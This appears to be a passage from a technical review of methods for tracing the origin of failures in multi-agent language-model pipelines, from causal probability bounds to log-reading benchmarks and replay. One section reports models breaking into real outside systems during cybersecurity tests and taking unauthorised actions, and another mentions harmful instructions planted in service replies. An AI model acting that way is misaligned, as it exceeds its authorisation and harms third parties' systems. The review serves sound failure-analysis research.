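Experiments on many runs can also fail to show whether one component's error caused another's in a particular run. *Root Cause Analysis of Outliers with Missing Structural Knowledge* (Okati, Garrido Mejia et al., 2024) gives an example with two binary variables, which we can adapt to a retriever and a writer. Suppose one writer ignores the retrieved passage and errs half the time, while another tosses a fair coin to decide whether to follow the passage or reverse it. Both err in half of runs whether the retriever is right or wrong, even if an experimenter sets the retriever's result. But in a run where the retriever and writer both erred, the retriever's error was irrelevant to the first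 writer's error and necessary for the second's. Both writers need exactly 1 bit of noise, so noise entropy doesn't distinguish them either.

### Following a failure back to its start

Errors further down the chain usually have a higher probability of necessity, so a high probability doesn't identify where a failure began. Suppose the planner errs in 10% of runs. The retriever errs in 90% of the runs with a planning error and 5% of the others, and the writer errs in 80% of the runs with a retrieval error and 5% of the others. If all three err in one run, and we assume monotonicity and no hidden causes, the retriever's error was necessary for the writer's with probability 0.9375. The planner's error could affect the writer only through the retriever, so its probability is lower, at 0.944 × 0.9375 ≈ 0.89. An investigator who picked the highest probability would blame the retriever, even though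 the retriever probably wouldn't have erred if the planner hadn't.

Lu, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Probability of Root Cause*, prove that this happens whenever all of one cause's influence passes through another. They propose a definition of a root cause for a single case with two conditions. Changing the root cause must be able to change the outcome, and nothing earlier may affect the outcome through it. From this they derive the probability that each component was the root cause. For the run above it works out as follows:

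| Component | Probability that its error was necessary | Probability that it was the root cause |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Retriever | 0.94 | 0.05 |
| Writer, whatever it received | – | 0.06 |

In one of their examples, a mechanical drive, a subsystem scores 0.71 on the older measure but has only a 0.06 probability of being the root cause, because its failures mostly start in one of its parts. These probabilities also change with new evidence, even when the causal graph stays the same. If an inspection shows that two parts are sound, the probability that the failure started in none of the listed components rises from 0.20 to 0.59.

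The method needs frequencies from many runs and the order of the components, but not the full graph. It also assumes monotonicity, no hidden common causes and independent noise. Timestamps often give the order. Where they don't, the entropic comparison could in principle help infer it, but it can't replace the other assumptions.

Tracing the arrows backwards from the failure would not be a safe substitute because, as Lu and colleagues point out, a cause of an event's cause need not be a cause of the event. For example, a system might have a main search tool and a backup that runs only if the main one fails, both of which would return the same outdated page. The main tool fails, which causes the backup to run, and the backup's page causes a wrong answer. But the main tool's failure made no difference to the answer, which would have been wrong either way.

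### Scoring how surprising each component's behaviour was

Engineers who maintain ordinary distributed software have to trace failures too. One of their approaches looks for the component that behaved most unusually, given what it received. Budhathoki, Minorics and colleagues (2022), in *Causal structure-based root cause analysis of outliers*, developed a detailed version that works like this:

1. Start with the causal graph. Use normal runs to estimate each component's equation and the usual distribution of its noise.
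2. For the failed run, calculate the noise value that each component must have had.
3. Measure how extreme the final result was, as −log of the probability that a normal run is at least as extreme. This is its *surprise score*.
4. Replace one component's noise by random draws from its normal distribution, and see how much less likely such an extreme result becomes. The change in the logarithm is that component's contribution.
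5. The contribution can depend on which other components already have normal noise, so average it over every order of replacement. The averages add up to the surprise score.

Budhathoki and colleagues tested the method on a river gauge just below where three rivers meet, using 3,267 daily measurements from normal operation. The method attributed extreme flows in March 2019 almost entirely to high flows upstream, as expected. In simulations, its rankings got worse as they removed 10%, 20% and 40% of the links from the causal graph.

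*Causal structure based root cause analysis of outliers* (Janzing, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of this work, uses a simpler score that measures how unexpected each value is given its direct causes. When a component errs, its score is −log₂ of its error rate for the input it received. In the run where the planner, retriever and writer all erred, the planner scores 3.3 bits, the retriever 0.15 and the writer 0.32. The planner stands out because the retriever and writer usually err when they receive bad input.

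The full method is harder to apply to error flags because step 2 requires recovering the noise from the recorded values. When the retriever and writer both err, the writer's noise could be "follows the passage" or "always wrong". The same ambiguity leaves the probability of necessity uncertain. An investigator could use the least-noise model to resolve it, but the contributions would then depend on the arbitrary choice between models described above.

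The number of normal runs also limits the surprise score. Okati and colleagues note that a score estimated from k runs can be at most log k, which is about 10 bits for 1,000 runs. If two agents do things that never occurred in those runs, they get the same score, even if one action was far stranger than the other.

Without a causal graph, one can still rank components by how rare their behaviour is overall. *Graph-Free Root Cause Analysis* (2026) notes that such methods commonly assume that the root cause has the highest anomaly score. *Root Cause Analysis of Outliers with Missing Structural Knowledge* (Orchard, Okati and colleagues, 2025), a later version of Okati's paper, partly justifies this assumption. It proves that a weak anomaly is unlikely to cause a much stronger one if there is a single root cause and at most one path between any two components. The second condition fails if a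 planner's message reaches the writer both directly and through the retriever.

This rule can fail even on a simple chain if the components catch most errors. Suppose the planner errs in 10% of runs, and the retriever errs in 30% of those runs and never otherwise. Retrieval errors then occur in only 3% of runs, so they score 5.1 bits against 3.3 for the planner's, and the rule picks the retriever. This doesn't contradict the theorem, since most planning errors do not lead to the rarer retrieval error. But an investigator who starts from a wrong answer that came through the retriever sees only the runs where a planning error did lead to a retrieval error. Given the planner's error, the retriever's error has a surprise of only 1.7 bits, less than the planner's 3.3, so the score that uses the graph correctly points to the planner.

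### Treating a failure as a changed mechanism

Another approach is to look for the component that started to work differently when the failures began. *Root Cause Analysis of Failures in Microservices through Causal Discovery* (Ikram, Chakraborty and colleagues) treats a fault as an intervention that changes one component's equation and leaves the others unchanged. Kocaoglu co-wrote the paper, but its method, RCD, uses independence tests and does not compare noise entropies.

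Suppose an update raises the retriever's error rate from 10% to 30%, while the writer still makes errors 80% of the time when the retriever is wrong and 5% of the time when it is right. The writer's overall error rate then rises from 12.5% to 27.5%, so both components look worse. RCD combines the records from before and after the update and adds a variable F, which is 0 for the earlier period and 1 for the later one. The writer's errors don't depend on F once the retriever's result is held fixed, but the retriever's errors depend on F whatever else is held fixed, so the retriever is the component that changed. To save time, RCD tests small groups of variables first, then compares the candidates from each group.

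RCD works without a causal graph, but it needs plenty of data from both the normal and failure periods. It also assumes causal sufficiency, meaning that no common causes are unmeasured. In simulations with 10,000 records from each period, it ranked the true cause first 98% of the time. On the Sock Shop test application, with five minutes of data from each period, it did so between 11% and 71% of the time, depending on the fault and the service.

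Ikram and colleagues also tried RCD on three real outages at a cloud provider. In one, the top-ranked measurement came from a cache that was not at fault, and they suspect an unrecorded variable affected both the cache and the faulty service. In another, the fault was in an outside component that nobody was monitoring. RCD could only identify the service that depended on it, which still helped narrow the search.

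Later methods reduce these requirements. *Root Cause Analysis of Failures from Partial Causal Structures*, also co-written by Kocaoglu, uses the period of normal operation before a failure to learn as much of the graph as possible. With a complete graph and a single root cause, each test can rule out many components at once. If a component behaves as before, the test rules out that component and everything upstream of it; otherwise, the root cause is among them. In a chain of eight components, three tests are enough to find it. In *Root Cause Analysis of Failures in Microservices via Bayesian Root Cause Discovery*, Lee, Zhou and Kocaoglu also start from a partial graph and criticise earlier methods for needing too many observations after the failure.

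Other methods handle hidden common causes or feedback loops. The method of Rahman and colleagues allows any number of hidden common causes but needs a partial order of the variables, which an agent log's timestamps could often provide. *Root Cause Analysis with Latent Confounders using Partial Ancestral Graphs* (2026) calculates bounds on an effect when hidden causes make it impossible to determine exactly, so it can still rank every candidate. *Root Cause Analysis of Outliers in Unknown Cyclic Graphs* (Schkoda and Janzing, 2026) shows how to find a short list of candidates in a system with feedback loops without knowing the graph. The result requires linear equations and a strong disturbance, so it doesn't directly apply to categories of error.

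The methods differ mainly in what an investigator must have before starting:

| Method | Causal knowledge | Normal runs | Runs from the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | Order of the components | Yes, together with failed ones, to estimate frequencies | One |
| Budhathoki and colleagues | Full graph and equations | Enough to estimate every equation | One |
| Orchard and colleagues | Graph, or none for the simplest rule | Enough to judge what is rare | One |
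| Ikram and colleagues (RCD) | None | Many | Many |
| Lee and colleagues | Partial graph | Enough to learn the graph | Several, but fewer than earlier methods |

All of them need normal runs for comparison, so a developer who deletes the logs of successful runs can't use any of them.

When the graph is learned from data, it is often the weakest part of the analysis. *Root Cause Analysis for Microservices based on Causal Inference* (2024), an evaluation of existing methods, found that all common causal discovery methods had difficulty with large graphs and with the direction of arrows. The entropic comparison addresses arrow direction, so it could help here if its assumption of low noise holds for the system.

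Methods that look for a changed mechanism suit a developer who wants to know why an agent pipeline's wrong answers became more common after Tuesday. In the revenue example, however, the planner had not changed. It made a mistake that it occasionally makes, so a comparison of two periods would find no difference.

### Incidents without similar runs, and failures that need two faults

Some failures are so unusual that a log contains almost nothing to compare them with. In a September 2026 assessment, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, examined four incidents in which its models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. They ran without the safeguards of the released versions, as is standard for such tests. Anthropic concluded that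 the models had also discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

Infosecurity Magazine reports that Anthropic's first search, of 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the four incidents, and that a broader search of 481 million found no others. Four incidents are too few to estimate frequencies reliably. A table for the entropic method, or for Tian and Pearl's bounds, would also need to include the tests in which a model was connected by mistake but did no harm. Such cases may exist, since Anthropic has given METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, access to transcripts outside the period of the incidents.

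The misconfiguration was certainly necessary, and no statistics are needed to show it, because a model without an internet connection can't break into a system on the internet. But if a model that took the evidence seriously would have stopped, this model's conduct was necessary too. Probabilities of necessity don't have to add up to 1, so both could be 1 here. Similarly, when an outcome requires two independent conditions, Lu and colleagues count each condition as a root cause, and also the pair.

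Rules that allow only one origin hide this. *A New Claude's Sandbox Failure Shows How AI Can Rationalize Real-World Harm* (Paganini, 2026) traces all four incidents to "the same root cause", the misconfiguration. Choosing the earliest decisive error would give the same answer. But Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also mentions a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, in which a Claude model was deliberately given internet access and still took unauthorised actions. Fixing misconfigurations would not have prevented that incident.

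Surprise scores can divide a failure between two causes, but the shares depend on how rare each cause is. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1% of tests are misconfigured and a model would go ahead despite the evidence in 20% of tests, independently of the configuration. Using Budhathoki and colleagues' calculation, the misconfiguration contributes log₂(1/0.01) ≈ 6.6 bits, or about three quarters of the total, and the model's conduct contributes log₂(1/0.2) ≈ 2.3 bits. If the testers instead provide internet access in every test, access contributes nothing and the model's conduct accounts for the whole total, although the model behaves no differently. The shares measure how unusual each cause was, which is different from how responsible it was for the incident.

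The entropic comparison does worse on these figures. Suppose the log records the misconfiguration and the break-in, but not whether the model ignored the evidence. In the true direction, from misconfiguration to break-in, the noise needs 0.72 bits to determine whether the model goes ahead. In the false direction, from break-in to misconfiguration, it needs only 0.07 bits, because a break-in always implies a misconfiguration and misconfigurations without a break-in are rare. The total scores are 0.80 and 0.09 bits, so both rules conclude that the break-in caused the misconfiguration. The same error can occur whenever a rare condition is necessary for a failure but usually harmless. In this case the order of events would reveal the error, because the misconfiguration existed before the model's first action.

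## What other methods achieve from logs, and what replay adds

Most researchers look for the origin of an agent failure by having a language model read the log, following the recorded messages back from the error, or rerunning part of the pipeline to see whether the outcome changes. The entropic method, which is meant to infer a causal direction from the frequencies of errors instead, would have to add something to what these approaches already achieve.

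### How well models read a log

The usual test is Who&When, Zhang and colleagues' benchmark of 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts marked the agent responsible and the decisive error in each run, although they were unsure about some labels. In 126 of the runs, a program had assembled the team of agents, and the other 58 came from a system built by hand. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports that runs by the program-assembled teams have at most ten turns, while the hand-built system's runs average 52 and reach 130.

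Zhang and colleagues tried three ways of asking a language model to find where a failure started. They showed it the whole log at once, showed it the log one step at a time, or had it repeatedly choose the half that contained the error. The best average accuracy was 53.5% for identifying the agent and 14.2% for identifying the step.

Newer methods do better. *AgenTracer*, for example, trained a fairly small model on failures whose origin its developers had established by replay or by planting the error themselves. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, compared it and three other methods, called CORRECT, RAFFLES and CHIEF, with rules that ignore the content of the log and always name the first, middle or last step. The step accuracies were:

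| Method | Generated runs (126) | Runs of the hand-built system (58) |
|---|---|---|
| Best rule that ignores content | 15.9% (first step) | 12.1% (last step) |
| Best original method in Who&When | 25.4% | 8.6% |
| AgenTracer | 37.3% | 20.7% |
| CORRECT | 38.1% | 17.2% |
| RAFFLES | 51.6% | 27.6% |
| CHIEF | Not compared | 29.3% |

On the longer runs, the best of the original methods did worse than always naming the last step. Only RAFFLES and CHIEF clearly beat that rule, and even CHIEF found only 17 of the 58 origins, against 7 for the rule. On the shorter runs, all the newer methods clearly beat the rule.

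Position can matter much more on other data. Naagarajan and Streif also collected failures on τ-bench, a test in which an agent serves simulated customers of an airline or a shop. In most of these failures, the agent took no harmful action but stopped too early or passed the customer to a human when it could still have completed the task. By convention, the label for such a failure marks the step where the agent gave up, usually the last one. On the three sets where such failures were most common, always naming the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time, and no method that read the log did as well.

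Naagarajan and Streif examined 596 failed runs, checking after each change the agent made to the database whether the correct actions could still produce the intended result. Only 66 runs (11.1%) contained a change that made success impossible. In such failures, the label tended to fall in the middle of the run, and the position rules did little better than chance. With the same agent, the proportion varied from 2.3% for the shop to 36.4% for the airline, and it was 87.4% for a different agent on a newer version of the test. Chen and colleagues define the origin as the step after which every continuation fails. Under that definition, many failures may have no origin before the run ends.

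### Two causal methods that need only logs

Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Failure Attribution and Critical Step Prediction Method for Multi-Agent Systems*, apply causal inference to the log itself. They first look for the responsible agent:

1. Draw an arrow from one step to another whenever the output of the first is part of the input of the second.
2. Reverse every arrow. They call the result the performance causal graph.
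3. Give each agent a *Shapley value*. This is a measure from game theory that adds the members of a team one by one, in every possible order, and averages how much the result changes when a given member joins.
4. Estimate how much the outcome would have improved if a given agent had worked normally. Multiply this by the agent's Shapley value, and blame the agent with the highest product.

A second procedure looks for the step:

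1. Describe each step by its technical difficulty, its interactions with other agents, its timing and the consistency of its content.
2. Use a neural network to condense the task, the configuration and the course of the run into a list of numbers, the *context vector*. It is meant to represent causes that several steps share.
3. Test which steps depend on each other once the context vector is held fixed, and use the vector again to direct the links that remain undirected.
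4. Estimate each step's effect on the failure along all the paths in the graph. Combine this with the simulated benefit of correcting the step and a measure of confidence, and rank the steps by the result.

Reversing the arrows is hard to justify. In Ma and colleagues' example, one agent collects incomplete data, which makes a second agent's analysis fail. Data and causal influence both go from the first agent to the second, so the original arrow was correct. The reversal does help in their tests, where step accuracy on the generated runs falls from 36.2% to 28.1% without it. But a better ranking of possible causes doesn't show that the graph describes causation correctly.

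With every part included, the method identified the right step in 36.2% of the generated runs and 18.2% of the longer ones. It identified the responsible agent in 48.5% and 56.8% respectively, and on the generated runs this was worse than showing a model the whole log (54.3%). These comparisons are uncertain because the old and new methods may not have been tested on the same failures. Ma and colleagues state that they kept 10% of the benchmark for testing, which is about 18 failures, perhaps six of them long, but their figures for the older methods match those that Zhang and colleagues obtained on the full benchmark.

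A repair experiment provides better evidence that the diagnoses are useful. Ma and colleagues took 50 failed runs, had a language model revise the step that their method identified as the cause, and reran each task from that step. The success rate was 37.8%, compared with 18.3% after a random revision and 15.4% with no revision.

Ma and colleagues recognise that hidden common causes, such as a fluctuating external service, can produce false links. They prove that their algorithm finds the true graph with enough data, but only under an assumption they call "contextual sufficiency". In effect, the context vector has to capture whatever influences several steps at once, which is possible only if hidden causes leave enough traces in the log. Even then, a rough measure of a hidden cause may not be enough to remove a false link. In the earlier example of agents A and B, a false link remained between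 the agents' errors even when a judge was right about a task's difficulty 90% of the time.

Wang (2026), in *AgentTrace*, uses a much simpler procedure that doesn't need a language model to analyse the log:

1. Make every action in the log a node. Connect consecutive actions by the same agent, messages with their recipients, and actions that produce data with those that use it.
2. Start from the action where the error became visible and follow the arrows backwards for up to ten steps. Every action reached is a candidate.
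3. Score each candidate on 17 features. Its position in the run, including its distance from the visible error, makes up 70% of the score, and its connections in the graph make up 20%. The rest comes from signs such as the word "error", a change of agent or hesitant wording.
4. Rank the candidates by their scores.

Wang generated 550 artificial failures in ten fields, from customer service to law, and planted one bug in each. AgentTrace ranked the right action first in 94.9% of them, and GPT-4, a model from 2023, did so in 68.5%. GPT-4's most common mistake was choosing the action where the error became visible. AgentTrace took about 0.12 seconds per run, compared with 8.3 seconds for GPT-4.

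Most of this success comes from position, which gives 87.3% accuracy on its own. The connections in the graph give only 34.5% alone, but adding them to position raises accuracy to 92.4%. The three other groups of features, which include everything about what the agents wrote, add only 2.5 percentage points. The generator placed 60% of the bugs in the second or third step and only 10% in the seventh or later. Wang argues that early mistakes have larger consequences because later agents build on them. This is plausible, but an investigator can't assume that errors in a real pipeline have the same distribution as the generator's.

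AgentTrace also assumes that the log is accurate and that each failure has one root cause. It does not account for hidden common causes. If an unrecorded outage made two agents fail, the method would still identify one of the recorded actions as the root cause. However, the order of actions and the recorded messages already give the direction of every arrow, so the entropic comparison is not needed to determine direction in such a graph.

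### Better logs compared with replay

Chen and colleagues measured the benefit of better logs and of replay on the same failures. Their benchmark, TraceElephant, contains 220 failed runs of three systems, with the full input and output of every step and a working copy of the system. For 175 of these runs, *ReCast* (2026) reports an average of 25 steps per run that could have started the failure, so a random guess would rarely be right.

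The method that did best without replay was a language-model agent that could search the log and look up details as needed. Chen and colleagues gave it different amounts of information, along with the correct answer to the task:

| Information available | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Everything except the inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Full log | 65.9% | 30.3% |
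| Full log and replay | 66.7% | 33.3% |

Recording the inputs and the system's configuration in the log raised step accuracy by about 13 percentage points. Replay added 3, which means the correct step was identified in about six more of the 220 failures. The replay was limited, though, because the method first chose suspected steps from the log, then changed the input of a suspected step and checked the effect over the next few steps. It did not run the whole task many times from each point.

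Without access to the correct answer, the same method identified the right step in 26.1% of cases from the full log and 27.6% with replay. An investigator may well lack the correct answer, since a user can report that an answer looks wrong without knowing the right one.

Early errors were especially hard to find in Magentic-One, one of the three systems, where an orchestrator directs a fixed team. Chen and colleagues found that the methods located 52% of the origins in the last third of a run but only 8% of those in the first third. They suggest that a bad plan may look reasonable until the actions based on it fail. The planner's mistake in the revenue example is this type of error.

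Replay can also help with the simpler question of whether a failure came from the agent or from a defect in the task. *Verifying the Verifiers* let language models investigate failed programming runs by executing code and running tests. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the best model scored 0.833 against human judgments, while the human judges scored 0.929 against each other. But not every model benefited from being able to run code, and the weaker models attributed failures to the task too often.

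### Whether the labels mark causes

All the step accuracies so far are measured against labels, most of which come from people reading logs. If the readers chose the wrong step, a method that found the true cause would be scored as wrong.

Researchers can avoid this problem by creating the failure themselves. *Who&When Pro* starts from successful runs, replays each one exactly up to a chosen point, injects one error there and lets the agent continue. This produced 12,326 failed runs from 26 benchmarks, each with a known position for the injected error. The paper reports that how accurately models attribute these failures varies systematically with the type of data, the way the question is put and the model family.

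A known injection point makes a much better label than a reader's opinion, but it doesn't prove that the injected error was necessary for the failure. Suppose an agent would fail in 30% of continuations from some point without the injection and in 90% with it. Tian and Pearl's bounds then imply that between 22% and 33% of the failures after an injection would have happened without it. Planted errors may also be easier or harder to recognise than agents' own errors.

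Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, used replay to test labels on natural failures. They studied single coding agents, which fix faults in software and whose results can be checked by running tests. For each failed run, they estimated

V(hₜ) = the probability that the agent succeeds if it continues from hₜ, the first t steps of the run.

To estimate V, the agent's chance of success after step t, Shen and colleagues rebuilt the state of the computer after that step, let the agent continue several times with its remaining steps, and counted the successes. V starts at the agent's usual success rate for the task and ends at 0, so the drop at each step measures how much of that chance was lost there. They began with eight continuations at regular intervals and added more around the largest drops.

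Shen and colleagues then asked four language models to mark the first mistake in 47 failed runs. At 66% of the marked steps, the agent's chance of success did not fall. Only 7 of the 188 answers named the step with the largest drop. The two newest models also reported mistakes in eight of ten successful runs. A human expert marked fewer false mistakes, but the chance of success did not fall at five of the ten testable steps the expert marked.

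This doesn't prove that most labels are wrong, because a decisive error need not lower V much. V already takes the agent's habits into account. If an agent almost always misreads a certain table, V is low before the agent reaches the table and hardly falls when the agent misreads it. Correcting the misreading could still save the run, which would make it a decisive error by Zhang and colleagues' definition. A developer deciding what to fix might care most about such a habit.

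Shen and colleagues' results cast doubt on the idea of a single origin. In 30 of the 47 runs, no single step accounted for half of the loss. The largest drop tended to come about 28% of the way through, usually before the agent had changed any code. It often coincided with an ordinary action such as reading a file, after which the agent adopted a wrong explanation of the fault. Someone reading the log would probably notice the later edit that acted on that explanation.

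### Causal Agent Replay

*Causal Agent Replay* applies replay to individual incidents. It can force a different action, replace a tool's result, edit the history or switch to another model. Its basic operation is *resampling*, in which the same agent makes the same decision again from the same information:

1. Choose a step k and keep every earlier action as it was.
2. Let the agent decide again at step k, and let everything after it run forward.
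3. Repeat this many times and count how often the run still fails.
4. Calculate the difference from the original failure, with a confidence interval.
5. Do the same for every other step, then name the latest step whose interval excludes zero.

The last rule addresses a problem with running the pipeline forward. Resampling an early step also resamples every later step, so the run may succeed even if the early step was harmless. For example, an agent might decide to grant an improper refund and then call the refund tool. Repeating only the call changes nothing, because the agent has already made the decision. Repeating the decision often prevents the refund, so the rule correctly identifies the decision. Repeating an earlier step would also have an effect, but only because it leads to a new decision.

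The rule works less well if later components can sometimes recover from a bad input. In the earlier run where the planner, retriever and writer all erred, and with the same error rates, resampling the planner would prevent the wrong answer about 85% of the time, resampling the retriever 28%, and resampling the writer 20%. With enough repetitions, all three effects are clearly above zero, so the rule selects the writer, even though the failure most likely began with the planner.

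The answer also depends on the number of repetitions. With ten repetitions per step, we would expect two successes after resampling the writer. A 95% bootstrap interval around that result includes zero, so under the rule we would move on to an earlier component.

For failures with several causes, *Causal Agent Replay* uses Shapley values. It keeps some steps as they were, resamples the others and measures how often the run fails. It then adds steps to the fixed group in many random orders and averages how much each one raises the failure rate. Suppose a run fails only if two steps both go wrong, and each goes wrong 30% of the time when resampled. The failure rate is 0.09 with both steps resampled, 0.3 with one fixed and 1 with both fixed. A step therefore adds 0.21 if it is fixed first and 0.7 if it is fixed second, and its Shapley value is the average, 0.455. The two values add up to 0.91,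 the whole difference between 1 and 0.09. Resampling one step at a time would give each an effect of 0.7, or 1.4 in total, which counts part of the effect twice.

These measures give very different answers for the run in which the planner, retriever and writer all erred:

| Component | Effect of resampling | Shapley value | Drop in V | Probability of being the root cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 0.85 | 0.19 | 0.57 | 0.89 |
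| Retriever | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Writer | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.20 | 0.06 |

The last column repeats the calculation from Lu and colleagues' method. The Shapley value measures how much each component's action contributed to the result, not where the failure began. It is highest for the writer because keeping the writer's wrong answer fixed guarantees failure, whatever the other components do.

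The first and third columns are related because the effect of resampling a step equals V just before that step. Subtracting the next step's effect therefore gives the drop in V, which for the planner is 0.85 − 0.28 = 0.57. An investigator who has already done the resampling can calculate these drops without any more resampling. The subtraction also removes the extra chances that later steps receive, and in this example the drops point to the planner.

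The tests of *Causal Agent Replay* used only two synthetic models. In the first, the middle of three steps decided the outcome, and the method identified that step. In the second, the run failed only when two steps both went wrong, and their estimated Shapley values were 0.44 and 0.45. These tests confirm that the calculations work on simple cases with a known answer, but not how often the method would find the origin of a failure in a real pipeline.

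### Does a replayed run match the original?

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that attributing an agent's failure to something in its history requires evidence from an intervention. In their test, an investigator would restore the agent and its environment to a state before the failure, change only the suspected part of the history and let the agent continue. The investigator could correct the suspected error, replace it with harmless text of the same length or attribute it to a different source. The investigator could also insert the error into a run that didn't have it.

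They give an example of how analysing logs alone can mislead. In a collection of 24,000 runs from a safety benchmark, harmful instructions reached the agents through replies from online services in 84.9% of the classifiable unsafe cases. This figure mostly reflects the benchmark's design, because its designers had put the harmful instructions in such replies in 84.6% of the tasks. It is therefore weak evidence that agents are especially gullible about them. After adjustment for the type of attack and behaviour, the data were compatible with service replies being either more or less dangerous than local files.

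Some facts about an agent's history are also hard to discover without an experiment. In a study that Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite, researchers took a wrong claim from a model's own reasoning and presented it, word for word, as a message from a user, a tool or the model's memory. The models explicitly corrected the claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often than when it appeared as their own reasoning. An investigator reading a log would see that a model accepted a wrong claim, but not that it would have corrected the same claim from another source.

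Replay supports such conclusions only if the restored system behaves like the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this on a simulated environment whose tools failed at random in 5% or 20% of calls. A fixed program chose the actions, so no language model was involved. They saved the environment at 24 points, restored it from the saved copies and compared each restored run with the original:

| Comparison | Differences with 5% tool failures | Differences with 20% tool failures |
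|---|---|---|
| Five restored copies with one another | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Restored copy with the original run | 9 of 24 | 20 of 24 |
| Restored copy with the original run, after also saving the position in the random sequence | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| State rebuilt by repeating the recorded steps, with the original run | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

The saved copies matched the original state in every recorded detail, but they did not include its position in the sequence from which the computer draws random numbers. The original run had already used part of that sequence when it was saved, while each restored copy started again at the beginning. The copies therefore agreed with one another but had different tool failures from the original, so comparing them only with each other would not have revealed the problem.

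These differences never changed the final result, because the program retried failed calls until they worked. Pakhomov and Nijkamp say they did not measure whether the differences would affect a language model. But a model might well respond to a failed search by trying a different source, which could lead to a different answer.

How exact a replay must be depends on the question. To find out what would have happened in one particular run, an investigator needs the same random events with and without the change. To estimate how much a change alters the chance of failure, the investigator needs only a restored system that produces each result with the same probability as the original, but has to run it many times with and without the change.

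For models on a provider's servers, only the second type of replay may be possible. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with the same random seed to one such model, and none of the four comparable pairs of answers matched. On a server they controlled, all 34 repeated calls gave the same answer.

They argue that researchers who use replay should measure and report how well it reproduces the original run, and they found no existing method that does. *Causal Agent Replay* proposes measuring how often a replayed agent takes the same action, but gives no figure.

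A replay can also succeed by luck. *ReplayRCA* (2026) cites a dataset in which rerunning failed tasks without any diagnosis repaired 6.9% of them. In Shen and colleagues' experiments, 39% of fresh attempts succeeded on tasks where restarting looked worthwhile. One successful run after a correction therefore doesn't show that the correction was responsible. *ReplayRCA* credits a diagnosis when acting on it causes an improvement, but notes that an effective repair need not target the earliest cause. In the revenue example, telling the checker to verify the year would prevent the wrong answer, although the planner made the first mistake.

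### When the pipeline cannot run again

Thorough replay requires many continuations, even with a working copy of the system. Shen and colleagues needed an average of 331 for each failed run, including about 55 that served only to test the labels. They could rebuild the original states for 74% of the runs they tried. Most of the others couldn't be rebuilt because they had printed values that changed every time. In simulations based on their results, the full procedure found the exact location of the largest drop in the agent's chance of success in only 28% of cases, and came within three steps of it in 47%. It was much better at finding a point after which that chance was almost zero.

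Knowing when an agent's measured prospects became poor can still be useful. Shen and colleagues estimate that restarting the agent then would raise its success rate on the affected tasks from 44% to 57%. They estimate that restarting it at the step a language model marked as the first mistake would instead lower the success rate by 3 to 8 percentage points, partly because the models also marked mistakes in runs that would have succeeded.

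Many deployed pipelines take actions that should not be repeated, such as sending emails, making payments or changing customers' records. Replaying a failure 300 times could do far more damage than the failure itself. Simulated tools avoid the damage, but they may behave differently from the real ones. *Causal Agent Replay* uses simulated tools in its demonstrations and excludes real tools with side effects. Other failures can't be replayed under the original conditions because the provider has withdrawn the model, the web page has changed, or the system belongs to another company that will share only its logs.

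An investigator may still be able to replay a single component. If the log contains the writer's full input, the investigator can send it to the same model 20 times as logged and 20 times with the right passage in place of the wrong one. This sends no email and works even if the rest of the pipeline no longer exists. Suppose the writer errs 16 times with the wrong passage and once with the right one. Its estimated error rates for this task are 80% and 5%, and by Tian and Pearl's bounds, the probability that the retriever's error was necessary is at least about 0.94. Twenty calls per passage give only rough estimates, but a hidden common cause can't distort them, because the investigator decided which passage the writer saw.

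This small experiment also shows whether the retriever's result influences the writer, without any assumption about the entropy of the noise. It requires access to the same version of the model and a log with full inputs. Default and output-only logs don't contain full inputs, and providers sometimes update models without notice, so the same version may no longer be available.

If neither full nor partial replay is possible, the investigator must rely on the log. Pakhomov and Nijkamp would accept a conclusion from logs alone if the method had first proved accurate on a representative set of cases that researchers had checked by intervention. A developer could test the entropic comparison, or any other method, this way on a copy of the pipeline with simulated tools before applying it to failures in the deployed pipeline.
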